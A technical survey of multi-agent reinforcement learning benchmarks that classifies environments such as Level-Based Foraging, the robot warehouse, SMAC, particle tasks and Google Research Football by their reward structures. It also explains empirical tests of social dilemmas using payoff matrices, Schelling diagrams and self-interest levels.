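These three pulls can also be used on their own to classify symmetric two-by-two games, by whether each of the two common-half numbers is positive or negative and by how all three numbers rank in magnitude. The four sign combinations and six rankings give 24 classes. The Prisoner's Dilemma occupies four of them. In one of the four, players get higher payoffs by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily, so those games fail the dilemma inequalities.

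Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two agents should each receive if they can make binding agreements and pay each other. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) calculates each agent's share by adding the largest reward in the common-reward half to what that agent can guarantee itself in the zero-sum half. For the donation dilemma this gives 2 + 0 for each agent, the same as mutual cooperation. In a worked example from *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), the cell with the highest total gives the agents 600 and 80. The common-reward half is worth 340 to each agent, and the zero-sum half is worth 100 to the first and −100 to the second. The agents should therefore end up with 440 and 240, which they can reach by playing for the 600 and 80 and having the first agent pay the second 160. Most test environments don't allow such payments, so the result is a benchmark for a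 fair division, not a prediction of what learning agents will do.

The zero-sum half can be large even when the agents aren't competing. Candogan and colleagues consider a game in which each agent gets 1 for its first action and −1 for its second, regardless of what the other does. The agents have no effect on each other, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Yet when they choose different actions, one gets 1 and the other −1, and the split puts that gap in the zero-sum half. A difference in units can have the same effect. The coordination game has no zero-sum half, but multiplying agent 2's rewards by 10 creates a large one. A large zero-sum half therefore indicates competition only if the two agents' rewards are in comparable units and each agent's actions affect the other.

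## Placing the common-reward, no-conflict and zero-sum benchmarks from their reward functions

An environment with moving robots or football players has no payoff table to inspect. It has code that computes a reward for each agent at each step, and settings that change what the code computes. These steps lead from the code to a class:

1. List the agents. Only programs that learn from a reward count. A scripted opponent, or one whose policy stays frozen during training, is part of the environment, like the walls.
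2. Find the reward function and write down what each agent receives for each event. Then add up each agent's rewards over an episode.
3. Look for wrappers, which are pieces of code that sit between the environment and the learning method and alter what passes between them. Some add all the agents' rewards together.
4. Look for shaping terms, meaning extra rewards for progress or penalties for mistakes, and check who receives them.
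5. If the agents form teams, compare rewards within each team and then between teams.
6. Apply the tests and record the class of the task, meaning one configuration of the environment: its map, number of agents and reward settings.

Step 2 asks for the reward both per step and per episode because the two can disagree. Suppose two agents divide a stock of food that always runs out before the episode ends. Each pick-up adds a positive reward, so the rewards at that step do not sum to zero, but the total over the episode never changes. In *Arena*, a platform of 35 games, Song, Wojcicki and colleagues (2019) define rewards as competitive if no change in any agent's policy can alter the sum of all agents' episode rewards. Arena can also check whether a designer's own reward function meets this definition. The episode total is reliable only if late rewards count as much as early ones. With discounting,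 both agents gain when they collect the food sooner, so the total is no longer fixed.

Teams of unequal size cause a similar problem at step 5. In MATE, an environment in which cameras try to keep moving targets in view, the targets earn rewards by delivering cargo and lose some while a camera covers them. According to MATE's *Reward Structure*, teammates receive only team rewards, so an idle agent gains when its teammate does. If eight targets each receive 1 and four cameras each receive −1, the rewards add up to 4, even though the two teams' interests are exactly opposed. Counting each team as a single player makes the total zero.

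### Level-Based Foraging from its reward formula

The foraging game described at the start shows how much depends on the settings. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, released the code that most researchers use. When a group of agents picks up an item f, each agent i in the group receives

rᵢ = (l_f / L) × (lᵢ / Σⱼ lⱼ),

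where l_f is the item's level, L is the sum of the levels of all items on the map, lᵢ is the agent's level, and Σⱼ lⱼ adds up the levels of the agents that took part. The first fraction is the item's value and the second is the agent's share of it. An item has the same total value whoever collects it, and a group that clears the map earns exactly 1 between them.

Take two agents with levels 1 and 2, and three items with levels 1, 2 and 3. The table gives their rewards in eighteenths:

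| Item | Agent 1 lifts it alone | Agent 2 lifts it alone | Both lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Level 2 | impossible | 6 | 2 and 4 |
| Level 3 | impossible | impossible | 3 and 6 |

With no discounting and enough time to collect everything, agent 1 does best if it takes the level-1 item alone and helps collect the other two, which earns it 8 and leaves 10 for agent 2. Agent 2 does best if it takes the first two items alone and shares only the last, which earns it 15 and leaves 3 for agent 1. The agents' favourite outcomes differ, so this is a conflict game.

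It is also a mixed-motive game. Whenever the agents clear the map, their returns add up to 18, so among these outcomes one agent's gain is the other's loss. But if they fail to cooperate on the level-3 item, their combined return is 9 lower. When agent 1 joins agent 2 at the level-2 item, it takes 2 from agent 2 without increasing the total.

Forced cooperation removes the rivalry by making every item so heavy that all the agents have to lift it together. Since the same group lifts every item, the shares never change. Agents with levels 1 and 2 always receive one third and two thirds of an item's value, so agent 2's return is twice agent 1's under every joint policy. The task is no-conflict because any joint policy that maximises one return also maximises the other. It is common-reward only if the agents' levels are equal, but dividing each agent's reward by its level would make it common-reward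 in every case.

The environment can draw new levels for each episode, which changes the agents' shares. If the agents see the whole map, they can still pick the best behaviour for each draw, and the task stays no-conflict. With a limited field of view, they may have to choose without knowing each other's levels. An agent's expected return then depends most on the draws in which its own share is large, so different joint policies can be best for the two agents.

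The same map becomes a common-reward task, a third class, if each agent receives the sum of both agents' rewards. Both agents then receive 3, 6 and 9 for the three items, no matter who lifts them.

Setting the flag `force_coop` to true gives a no-conflict task in the original level-based foraging code but a common-reward task in POSGGym's reimplementation. *lb-foraging*, the documentation of the original code, lists a cooperative mode, in which agents always need each other, and a shared reward, in which they all receive the same amount, as separate variants. There, `force_coop` turns on the cooperative mode. In POSGGym's *Level Based Foraging*, it makes all agents share all rewards.

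The classification also depends on normalisation. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning environment*, the package's own page, shows that the code first rewards each participant with its own level times the item's level, and an optional later step divides this by the group's combined level. Without that division, a helper does not reduce its partner's reward. Both agents in the example then reach their maximum if they lift everything together, but agent 1 also reaches its maximum if it takes the level-1 item alone, which leaves agent 2 below its maximum. The agents' sets of best outcomes overlap but are not identical, so the task narrowly fails the no-conflict test even though one outcome is best for both. Such cases are common enough to deserve their own note, "conflict, with a shared favourite".

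### Wrappers that add up the rewards

Many researchers run foraging tasks through EPyMARL, a library of learning methods that Papoudakis and colleagues published with their benchmark. *EPyMARL 2.0*, by Agents Lab, the research group that maintains the library, explains that earlier versions always gave every agent the sum of the individual rewards. The newer version still does this by default, but users can keep the rewards separate by setting `common_reward` to False. They can also choose the mean instead of the sum, which only changes the reward's scale.

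The wrapper is needed because three of the methods in EPyMARL, COMA, VDN and QMIX, work only with a common reward, while IQL, IPPO, MAPPO and several others accept individual ones. A comparison that includes QMIX will therefore normally use summed rewards, regardless of how the environment's rewards are documented. Papoudakis and colleagues state that the agents receive identical rewards in all 25 of their tasks. Several of their methods score 1.00 on a small forced-cooperation map, which means that the team collected everything. On maps with random levels, a high score shows that the team can clear the map together. It doesn't show how the same methods would behave if each agent kept its own reward, because that is a different game.

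In foraging tasks with forced cooperation and fixed levels, summing the rewards only rescales each agent's reward, so every best response stays the same. In tasks with random levels, summing removes the competition for light items, which the documentation presents as half the environment's purpose.

The Farama Foundation's *Source code for momaland.utils.parallel_wrappers* includes a wrapper that merges all the agents into one central agent. This agent receives everyone's observations, or the full state if available, and the sum of everyone's rewards, and it picks all the actions. None of the multi-agent classes applies because only one decision-maker is left.

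### Does "collaborative" mean no-conflict? The warehouse test

In the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), robots fetch requested shelves from a grid, carry them to a goal location, and must put each shelf back before fetching another. Whenever a robot delivers a shelf, a new request replaces the old one. *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)* sets the reward at 1 per delivery and lets users choose between cooperative rewards and individual rewards, which go only to the robot that made the delivery.

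Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, a widely used overview, labels this environment "collaborative", which it loosely defines as agents having aligned ultimate goals but different rewards. That sounds like a no-conflict game, so the label is worth checking.

With individual rewards, robot 1's return counts only its own deliveries. By default there are as many open requests as robots, so a shelf that robot 2 delivers is one that robot 1 cannot. Loaded robots also block the corridors. The best joint policies for robot 1 would have robot 2 stay out of the way, or carry requested shelves to free spots nearer the goal and leave them there for robot 1 to deliver. The same holds for robot 2 with the roles swapped. It is hard to see how one joint policy could be best for both, so the individual-reward task is classified here as a conflict game. This classification rests on argument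 rather than calculation, because nobody has solved the warehouse exactly.

The conflict is mild because new requests keep arriving, so losing one shelf matters little. Papoudakis and colleagues also observed that two robots rarely get stuck in the narrow passages, even on the smallest map, though four need much more coordination. Agents Lab measures performance by the sum of all agents' returns. This is a sensible goal for a warehouse owner, but a robot that learns from its own deliveries has no direct incentive to pursue it.

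With summed rewards, the task is common-reward. Papoudakis and colleagues use this version in their benchmark, calling the warehouse "cooperative" in the main text and "collaborative" in an appendix. InstaDeep's *Robot Warehouse*, a separate implementation, has a built-in shared reward equal to the number of shelves delivered at that step, which every agent receives. It also ends the episode after a collision, whereas the original code resolves the collision and continues. Results from the two implementations are not comparable, despite their nearly identical names.

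PressurePlate, another environment labelled "collaborative", comes closer to no-conflict. Agents pass through a row of locked rooms, and in each room one agent has to stay on a plate to keep the next door open. Each agent's reward depends on its distance to its own plate. If the agents don't obstruct each other, the one assigned to the first plate gets its maximum reward by walking straight there, whatever the others do. An agent with a later plate also needs the earlier doors to open quickly. One joint policy is best for every agent, but the first agent does equally well under many others in which its co-players wander about, so this is again a conflict game with a shared favourite.

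The strict test can class a task as a conflict game even when the agents barely affect each other. In the particle task Multi Speaker-Listener, four "towers" each guide one "rover" to a destination, and each pair is rewarded only for its own rover. A pair's reward doesn't depend on what the other pairs do, so the joint policies that are best for it include some that are terrible for the others. The pairs therefore have different sets of best joint policies, and the task counts as a conflict game although they have nothing to compete over. Song and colleagues avoid this by putting rewards that no other agent can influence in a separate category, "isolated".

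### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players build five coloured stacks in ascending order. It is difficult because each player sees everyone's cards except their own and depends on a limited supply of hints. The team receives a single score between 0 and 25 for the cards it has placed, so the game is common-reward.

In Overcooked, cooks in a cramped kitchen put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) uses three layouts: a small room, a ring-shaped one, and one in which each cook has a separate area with its own advantages. The cooks share a reward for each soup they deliver, so the basic task is common-reward. Because soups take many steps, the environment also offers rewards for intermediate progress. The task remains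 common-reward if every cook receives these, but if only the cook who places an onion is rewarded for it, the cooks have a reason to compete for onions. Overcooked is also popular for testing how agents cope with unfamiliar partners, but using it this way doesn't change its class.

### Opponents that don't learn

StarCraft II is a war game, and researchers usually treat the full game as competitive. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, uses only the battles. Each agent controls one unit, such as a marine, and sees only what is nearby. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy army. The agents share a reward for damage dealt and enemies killed, with a large bonus for winning.

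SMAC is common-reward only because the enemy is a fixed program, which has no return to maximise and so counts as part of the environment under step 1. If a second group of learning agents controlled the enemy army, the task would have to be reclassified, and it wouldn't automatically be zero-sum. With the same reward rule on both sides, two armies that damage each other would both earn positive rewards. To make the battle zero-sum, a designer would have to give one army the negative of the other's reward.

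The reward shaping in SMAC doesn't affect its class, since every agent receives the same extra reward, but it affects what the agents learn to do. Papoudakis and colleagues found that higher returns do not always mean higher win rates. Two papers can both classify SMAC as common-reward and still rank methods differently because one reports returns and the other reports win rates.

Freezing an opponent can turn a competitive task into a common-reward one. The particle environments (MPE) are a set of small tasks in which discs move about a plane. In Predator-Prey, three predators chase a faster prey. In Adversary, two agents try to reach a secret landmark without revealing which one it is to a third agent, the adversary. Papoudakis and colleagues trained all the agents together for 25,000 episodes, then froze the policies of the prey and the adversary and trained new teams against them. The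 remaining agents share a reward, so both tasks became common-reward. The frozen policy is part of the task, so researchers who train their own prey are running a slightly different test.

### Adversarial particle tasks are only roughly zero-sum

When the prey and the adversary do learn, people tend to call these tasks zero-sum. Farama's *MPE*, the current documentation, instead describes five tasks as adversarial and adds that one side's reward does not always exactly match the other's punishment.

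In Predator-Prey, for example, all three predators receive a reward when one of them catches the prey, but only the one prey is penalized. If the amounts are equal, the four rewards add up to twice that amount. Counting the predators as one player with a single reward makes the rewards for a catch sum to zero. But the prey is also penalized for leaving the visible area, to stop it from running away, and no predator gains from that. Giving the predators a matching reward would restore the zero sum, but it would change their incentives, unlike offsetting an effort penalty in a one-shot game. The predators can influence where the prey goes, so they would have a new reason to herd it out of the visible area.

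In Adversary, let d be the landmark's distance from the nearer of the two good agents, and D its distance from the adversary. The good team receives D − d and the adversary receives −D. If the team's reward is counted once, the total is −d, which depends on how close the good agents get to the landmark. Increasing D helps the team and hurts the adversary equally, but d affects only the team's reward.

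The cooperative particle tasks also need checking. In Speaker-Listener, one agent knows the destination and another has to travel there. Both receive the negative of the traveller's distance from the destination, so their rewards are identical. In Spread, three agents try to cover three landmarks without colliding. Agents Lab calls Spread fully cooperative, but Farama describes the rewards in the cooperative tasks as a mixture based on an agent's own success and that of the others. If only the agents that collide receive the penalty, Spread does not satisfy the common-reward equation, and the third agent may prefer a faster plan in which the other two collide.

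### How progress rewards break a zero-sum football match

*Google Research Football* (2019) introduced a football simulator with two reward settings. Under the scoring reward, a team gets +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. Because goals are rare, the checkpoint reward adds 0.1 the first time a team has the ball in each of ten regions of the opponent's half, up to 1 per episode. A team that scores also receives any checkpoint rewards it hasn't yet collected, so it doesn't lose reward by scoring from long range.

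If one learner controls each team and only goals count, the match is a two-player zero-sum game. If both teams also receive checkpoint rewards, the goal rewards still cancel out but the checkpoint rewards do not. Two teams that each carry the ball through all ten regions without scoring receive 1 each, while two teams that defend well may both receive 0. Both teams can therefore gain if both defend less. This makes the match a mixed-motive game, and agents that learn to defend loosely would be responding correctly to their rewards. A simple fix is to subtract each team's checkpoint reward from the other team's total, which makes the sum zero again and still rewards teams for carrying the ball through the regions.

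Most multi-agent papers instead use the simulator to have several agents play for one team against scripted opponents. With either the scoring or the checkpoint reward, the task is then common-reward as long as the whole team receives the reward. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in two short attacking scenarios and rewards only goals because that is harder. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds checkpoints to a scenario in which one attacker runs at a goalkeeper, making the maximum return 2 per episode. A return of 1 means a goal under the scoring reward, but with checkpoints an attacker can also reach 1 without scoring.

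### Board and card games

OpenSpiel and PettingZoo are collections of games behind a common programming interface, so neither belongs to a single class. OpenSpiel concentrates on turn-based games. Among them, chess, Go and backgammon are two-player zero-sum games, up to a constant. Poker is zero-sum for any number of players. In bridge, two partnerships oppose each other and partners share a score, so step 5 applies. OpenSpiel also includes Hanabi, which is common-reward.

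PettingZoo is just as varied. It contains Go, Connect Four, Texas hold'em, the particle tasks and two versions of the video game Pong. In the ordinary version, each player tries to get the ball past the other, while in Cooperative Pong both try to keep it in play as long as possible. Papadopoulos and colleagues count Cooperative Pong among their fully cooperative tasks, along with Pistonball, in which a row of pistons must move a ball to the left edge of the screen.

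### Where the published labels disagree

Most disagreements over how to label an environment come from different definitions of the labels. Agents Lab, for example, calls an environment "mixed" if it offers more than one type of task. *lb-foraging* and InstaDeep's *Level-Based Foraging Environment* call foraging a "mixed cooperative-competitive" game, which describes the agents' motives within a single task. MARLlib's *Part 3. A Collective Survey of MARL*, the guide to a library of learning methods, reserves "mixed mode" for competitive tasks that also involve some cooperation, such as battles between groups.

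The meaning of "collaborative" varies as much. Agents Lab uses the word for tasks in which the agents' goals are aligned. MARLlib requires only that agents have individual rewards, and warns that these may cause conflicts of interest. That definition fits the warehouse better. Song and colleagues use it for games where no agent's gain is another's loss. Their most common example is an identical reward for everyone, which the other two sources would call cooperative. MARLlib also notes that copying a team reward to each agent turns a cooperative task into a collaborative one. The copy changes no payoff, so by that standard the label depends on how the software delivers the reward.

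Agents Lab calls SMAC cooperative because the agents' rewards are identical. Papadopoulos and colleagues call SMAC and Google Research Football "cooperative-competitive", and keep "fully cooperative" for tasks with no opposing side, scripted or otherwise. They do so because they think fighting bots takes different skills from, say, dividing up work in a warehouse. The distinction is useful, but it concerns what the environment contains rather than how the agents' rewards relate, since both kinds of task are common-reward.

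In the particle task Push, one agent tries to reach a landmark and another pushes it away. MARLlib gives it as an example of a zero-sum game, while Farama lists it among the adversarial tasks that may not be exactly zero-sum. For PressurePlate, Agents Lab reports frequent individual rewards, while Papadopoulos and colleagues report rare rewards in a fully cooperative task. A wrapper that sums the agents' rewards could explain the change from individual to shared rewards, but it couldn't make frequent rewards rare, so it is worth checking the code of the version in use.

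The table places the main tasks by their rewards. "Own" means that each agent keeps the reward it earned.

| Task | Reward rule | Class | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, random levels | Own share of each item, by level | Conflict, mixed-motive | Mixed |
| Foraging, forced cooperation | Fixed share of every item | No-conflict (with full view or fixed levels) | Cooperative |
| Foraging, rewards summed | Same value to all | Common-reward | Fully cooperative |
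| Warehouse, own rewards | 1 to the robot that delivers | Conflict | Collaborative |
| Warehouse, rewards summed | 1 to all per delivery | Common-reward | Cooperative |
| PressurePlate, own rewards | Distance to own plate | Conflict, with a shared favourite | Collaborative or fully cooperative |
| SMAC | Shared reward for damage, kills and winning | Common-reward | Cooperative or cooperative-competitive |
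| Hanabi | Team score | Common-reward | Cooperative |
| Overcooked, soups only | Shared reward per soup | Common-reward | Fully cooperative |
| Speaker-Listener | Same distance penalty for both | Common-reward | Fully cooperative |
| Spread | Shared distance penalty, plus collisions | Common-reward only if all pay for collisions | Fully cooperative |
| Predator-Prey, learning prey | Catches, plus a boundary penalty for the prey | Conflict, roughly zero-sum between sides | Competitive |
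| Predator-Prey, frozen prey | Shared reward for catches | Common-reward | Fully cooperative |
| Football, one team against scripted opponents | Shared reward for goals, with or without checkpoints | Common-reward | Cooperative or cooperative-competitive |
| Football, two learning teams, goals only | +1 and −1 | Zero-sum | Competitive |
| Football, two learning teams, checkpoints | Goals, plus up to 1 for each team | Conflict, mixed-motive | Competitive |
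| Chess, Go, Connect Four, two-player poker | Win or loss, or chips won and lost | Zero-sum | Competitive |
| Gathering, Wolfpack, Clean Up, Harvest | Mostly own rewards | Depends on the dilemma inequalities | Social dilemma or mixed |

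## Testing whether an environment is a social dilemma

Gathering, Wolfpack, Clean Up and Harvest are the best-known social dilemmas played on a grid, but their reward functions alone don't show that they are dilemmas. In Harvest, an agent gets 1 for each apple it eats. An orchard with an endless supply of apples could have the same reward rule without being a dilemma. Harvest is a dilemma because apples grow back more slowly when there are fewer nearby, so eating one now can lower everyone's rewards much later in the episode.

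In a grid environment, cooperation is a property of whole policies, not single actions. A tester therefore has to obtain cooperative and defecting policies, have them play one another, and compare their returns.

### Estimating a payoff table from trained policies

Leibo and colleagues reduce a two-agent environment to a payoff table in four steps:

1. Pick a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower one count as cooperative and policies above the upper one as defecting. Those in between count as neither.
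2. Train agents under conditions that produce both kinds of policy.
3. Draw a policy for each agent and let the two play an episode. Repeat this for all four pairings until the average returns settle.
4. Read R, S, T and P off the averages and check the dilemma inequalities.

The result is called an empirical payoff matrix, and the environment is called a sequential social dilemma if the inequalities hold from at least one starting state. Strictly, the label applies to the environment together with the two sets of policies, so choosing different policies can change whether it applies.

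In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and an eaten apple reappears after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a while. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of beam shots divided by the time both agents were in play. They trained agents for 40 million steps under many combinations of apple delay and removal time. Scarce apples and long removals produced aggressive policies, while plentiful apples and short removals produced peaceful ones.

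They then used policies from the two extremes as defectors and cooperators and played them against each other at every combination of settings. Most of the combinations that satisfied the inequalities were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed is present because an agent that removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Fear is present because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never has time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

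In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set capture distance receives a reward, which includes a team bonus if both are there. Defection means hunting alone. When the wolves learned to cooperate, either they found each other first and hunted as a pair, or one found the prey and waited for the other. Policies learned in tasks with a large capture distance and a large team bonus served as cooperators, and policies learned in tasks where both were small served as defectors. Depending on the settings, the payoff table for these policies was a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

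Some settings of Gathering did not satisfy the inequalities, so the claim that Gathering is a social dilemma is incomplete unless it specifies the apple delay and the removal time.

### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

With five agents and two kinds of policy, a payoff table already has 32 cells. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, count cooperators instead. They plot two lines in what they call a Schelling diagram, after the economist's work on group choices. The first line, C(x), is an agent's average return from cooperating when x of its co-players cooperate. The second, D(x), is its return from defecting against the same co-players. A game with n agents is a sequential social dilemma if:

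- C(n − 1) > D(0), so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- C(n − 1) > C(0), so mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator;
- D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), when x is large (greed), or both.

This notation comes from *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Hughes and colleagues count the agent itself among the cooperators, so the second condition becomes a comparison with the average return of zero cooperators.

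*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) includes a three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma that illustrates how to read the lines. Each cooperator gives both of its co-players a reward of 1.5, and each defector gives itself a reward of 1.

| Cooperating co-players, x | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from cooperating, C(x) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Return from defecting, D(x) | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

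A defector gets 1 more than a cooperator in every column, so both fear and greed are present, yet three cooperators get 3 each and three defectors get only 1 each. The lines also show the equilibria. A group with k cooperators is stable if no cooperator gains by switching, meaning C(k − 1) ≥ D(k − 1), and no defector gains by switching, meaning D(k) ≥ C(k). In this table, only k = 0 is stable.

Hughes and colleagues applied the test to two five-agent environments. In Clean Up, agents eat apples in an orchard. Waste keeps entering a river some distance away, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow. Cleaning the river earns nothing and takes an agent away from the orchard. This makes Clean Up a public-goods dilemma, in which an individual gives up reward to provide something everyone shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which an individual gains by using up something everyone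 shares. At each step, an empty spot grows a new apple with probability 0.05 if at least three apples are nearby, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and 0 if there are none. In both environments, agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's.

The researchers obtained the two kinds of policy by changing the environment for some of the agents. In Harvest, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. In Clean Up, they stopped the defectors from cleaning and gave the cooperators a small group reward. Both diagrams met the conditions. This approach needs no behavioural threshold, but it measures policies that the designer imposed, and agents that train in the unmodified environment may never behave like either kind.

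Guo, Fang and colleagues instructed a language model, GPT-6-Luna, instead of training agents. Their versions of the two environments have hidden rules that the agents must discover. The five agents' prompts differed in only one item, which told each agent to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. In the Harvest version, an agent scored higher by defecting, whatever the others did. In the Clean Up version there was greed but no fear, because a lone cooperator among defectors scored higher than a defector in a group where nobody cooperated. The two lines therefore cross, and the stable groups contain both cooperators and defectors, as in Chicken. These diagrams come from one model and three random seeds for each mix of roles, although the main experiments compare eight models.

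The same test works on people. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) reports a Schelling diagram for human players of Clean Up, with significance tests for the conditions. Players earned an average of 372 when everyone in their group cooperated and 110 when everyone defected.

### Measuring how much reward agents must share

A Schelling diagram shows that a temptation exists, but its height depends on the units of reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure the temptation by how much reward the agents would have to share to remove it. Suppose each agent keeps a share s of its return and divides the rest equally among its n − 1 co-players. Agent i then ends up with

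R′ᵢ = s Rᵢ + ((1 − s) / (n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ.

The game is unchanged when agents keep all of their own returns (s = 1). It becomes common-reward when s = 1/n, because every agent then receives the average of all returns. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share agents can keep while each still prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do.

In a payoff table this takes only a few lines of algebra. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, S = −5, T = 0 and P = −3. An agent that defects against a cooperator keeps s × 0 and receives (1 − s) × (−5) from its partner. The other cells work in the same way:

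| The co-player | Return from cooperating | Return from defecting | Cooperating pays more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | −1 | −5(1 − s) | s < 0.8 |
| defects | −5s | −3 | s < 0.6 |

Cooperation has to be better in both rows, so the level is 0.6. At exactly 0.6, the agent is indifferent when facing a defector. Between 0.6 and 0.8, an agent does best to copy its partner, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, the levels are 3/4 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 for both Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

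In a grid environment, training has to replace the algebra. The in-between range matters here, because agents that start out cooperative might stay that way even though selfish agents would never have become cooperative. Willis and colleagues therefore start from selfish policies:

1. Train one agent alone, then add agents one at a time, with each keeping all of its own reward.
2. Continue training these policies while lowering s in stages, from a point where an agent's own reward counts 20 times as much as a co-player's to a point where they count equally. Each stage lasts 9,000 episodes.
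3. Repeat everything with five random seeds and record the total return at the end of each stage.
4. Find the s with the highest average total. Then use Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, to see which other values did significantly worse (p below 0.1). The estimate of s* is the largest value that did not.

The environments came from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. Commons Harvest (Melting Pot's version of Harvest) and Clean Up each had seven agents. The table gives the average total returns around the critical values.

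| Share kept, s | Weight of own reward against one co-player's | Commons Harvest | p | Clean Up | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 | 0.01 | | |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | best | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | best |
| 0.22 | 1.7 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 1.3 | | | 4,313 | 0.17 |

The estimates are 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up. These ranges are gaps between the values tested, not confidence intervals. With the more usual cut-off of p = 0.05, both environments would have the same estimate, because a share of 0.29 would no longer count as significantly worse in Clean Up. Noisy results generally raise the estimate, because the test misses real losses at higher values of s.

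Levels for groups of different sizes are hard to compare directly, so it is better to compare the values in the second column. With seven agents, a level of 0.29 means that an agent can weigh its own reward 2.5 times as heavily as any one co-player's. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has a higher level, 0.6, but with two agents this means only 1.5 times as heavily.

In the first training stage, the total return in Commons Harvest was highest with a single agent. With two to four agents, all five seeds still reached good outcomes. With five to seven, the total collapsed because the agents quickly ate every apple and nothing grew back. The agent that eats an apple gets the whole reward but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone else, so its own part of that loss shrinks as the group grows. A tester who tried Commons Harvest with only three agents might see no sign of a dilemma.

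Sharing rewards undid most of the damage but did not produce the best possible outcome. Seven agents with a common reward would have done better if six of them had waited in a corner while the seventh followed the policy it had learned alone. The method therefore compares each s with the best result reached in training, which can be well below what the best joint policy would achieve.

### An apparent dilemma that failed the test

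Externality Mushrooms looks like a typical social dilemma. Five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the eater, a green one gives 2 split among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 split among everyone except the eater. Orange ones destroy red ones. Judging by immediate rewards, a selfish agent should eat red mushrooms, since each gives it 1, while a green one gives it only 0.4.

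However, the total fell slightly when agents shared rewards. Willis and colleagues then drew a Schelling diagram and found that the total was highest when one agent defected, and that agents were generally better off with the cooperative policies. This is because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Even a purely selfish agent therefore has good reason to eat green mushrooms, since it benefits later when its co-players eat the new ones.

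Agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. Each could have gained by switching, but they never discovered this. Low returns among selfish learners are therefore not enough to show a dilemma, because the learners may have failed to find what was in their own interest.

### Where the definitions disagree

The 2025 study also has a stricter definition of a social dilemma than the earlier two. It has three conditions:

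- The total return is higher if an agent cooperates than if it defects, whatever the others do.
- For every agent, there is at least one combination of co-player policies against which it earns more by defecting.
- All agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In a symmetric two-agent table, this amounts to the 2017 inequalities plus T + S > 2P, which means the pair must earn more in total with one cooperator than with none. The 2018 definition for larger groups is looser than either set of inequalities because it has no counterpart to 2R > T + S.

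| Game | R, S, T, P | 2017 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Stag Hunt with a better hare | 4, 0, 3, 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Coordination game | 2, 0, 0, 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with mild mutual defection | 4, 0, 5, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a large temptation | 3, 0, 7, 1 | no | yes | no |

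In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, an agent that cooperates with a defector lowers the pair's total reward from 4 to 3. Two defectors therefore have no reason to switch alone, even if they share a common reward. If an agent weights its own reward by s and its partner's by 1 − s, cooperating with a defector is worth 3(1 − s) and defecting is worth 2. Cooperating is better only if s is below 1/3, so the agent would have to value its partner's reward more than its own. The stricter definition excludes both the Stag Hunt and the coordination game because sharing rewards still leaves a coordination problem.

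Willis and colleagues (2023) had already argued for this strictness with a three-agent game called Too Many Cooks in Prison. The game is the three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma above, with 1 subtracted from everyone's reward whenever all three choose the same action. Three cooperators now get 2 each, for a total of 6. If one of them defects, it gets 4 and the others get 1.5 each, for a total of 7. The game passes the 2018 test, but the best outcome for the group includes a defector, and the agents also have to settle who defects. Willis and colleagues regard this as a dilemma combined with a coordination game.

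The argument is sound for payoff tables, but in a richer environment it makes the label depend heavily on what "cooperate" means. Clean Up works best with a division of labour. In the most successful groups that Hughes and colleagues trained, two of the five agents did a lot of cleaning. If cooperating meant cleaning all the time, a fifth full-time cleaner would probably lower the total reward, and Clean Up would not meet the 2025 definition. It does meet the definition because the cooperative policies in that study respond to the state of the river.

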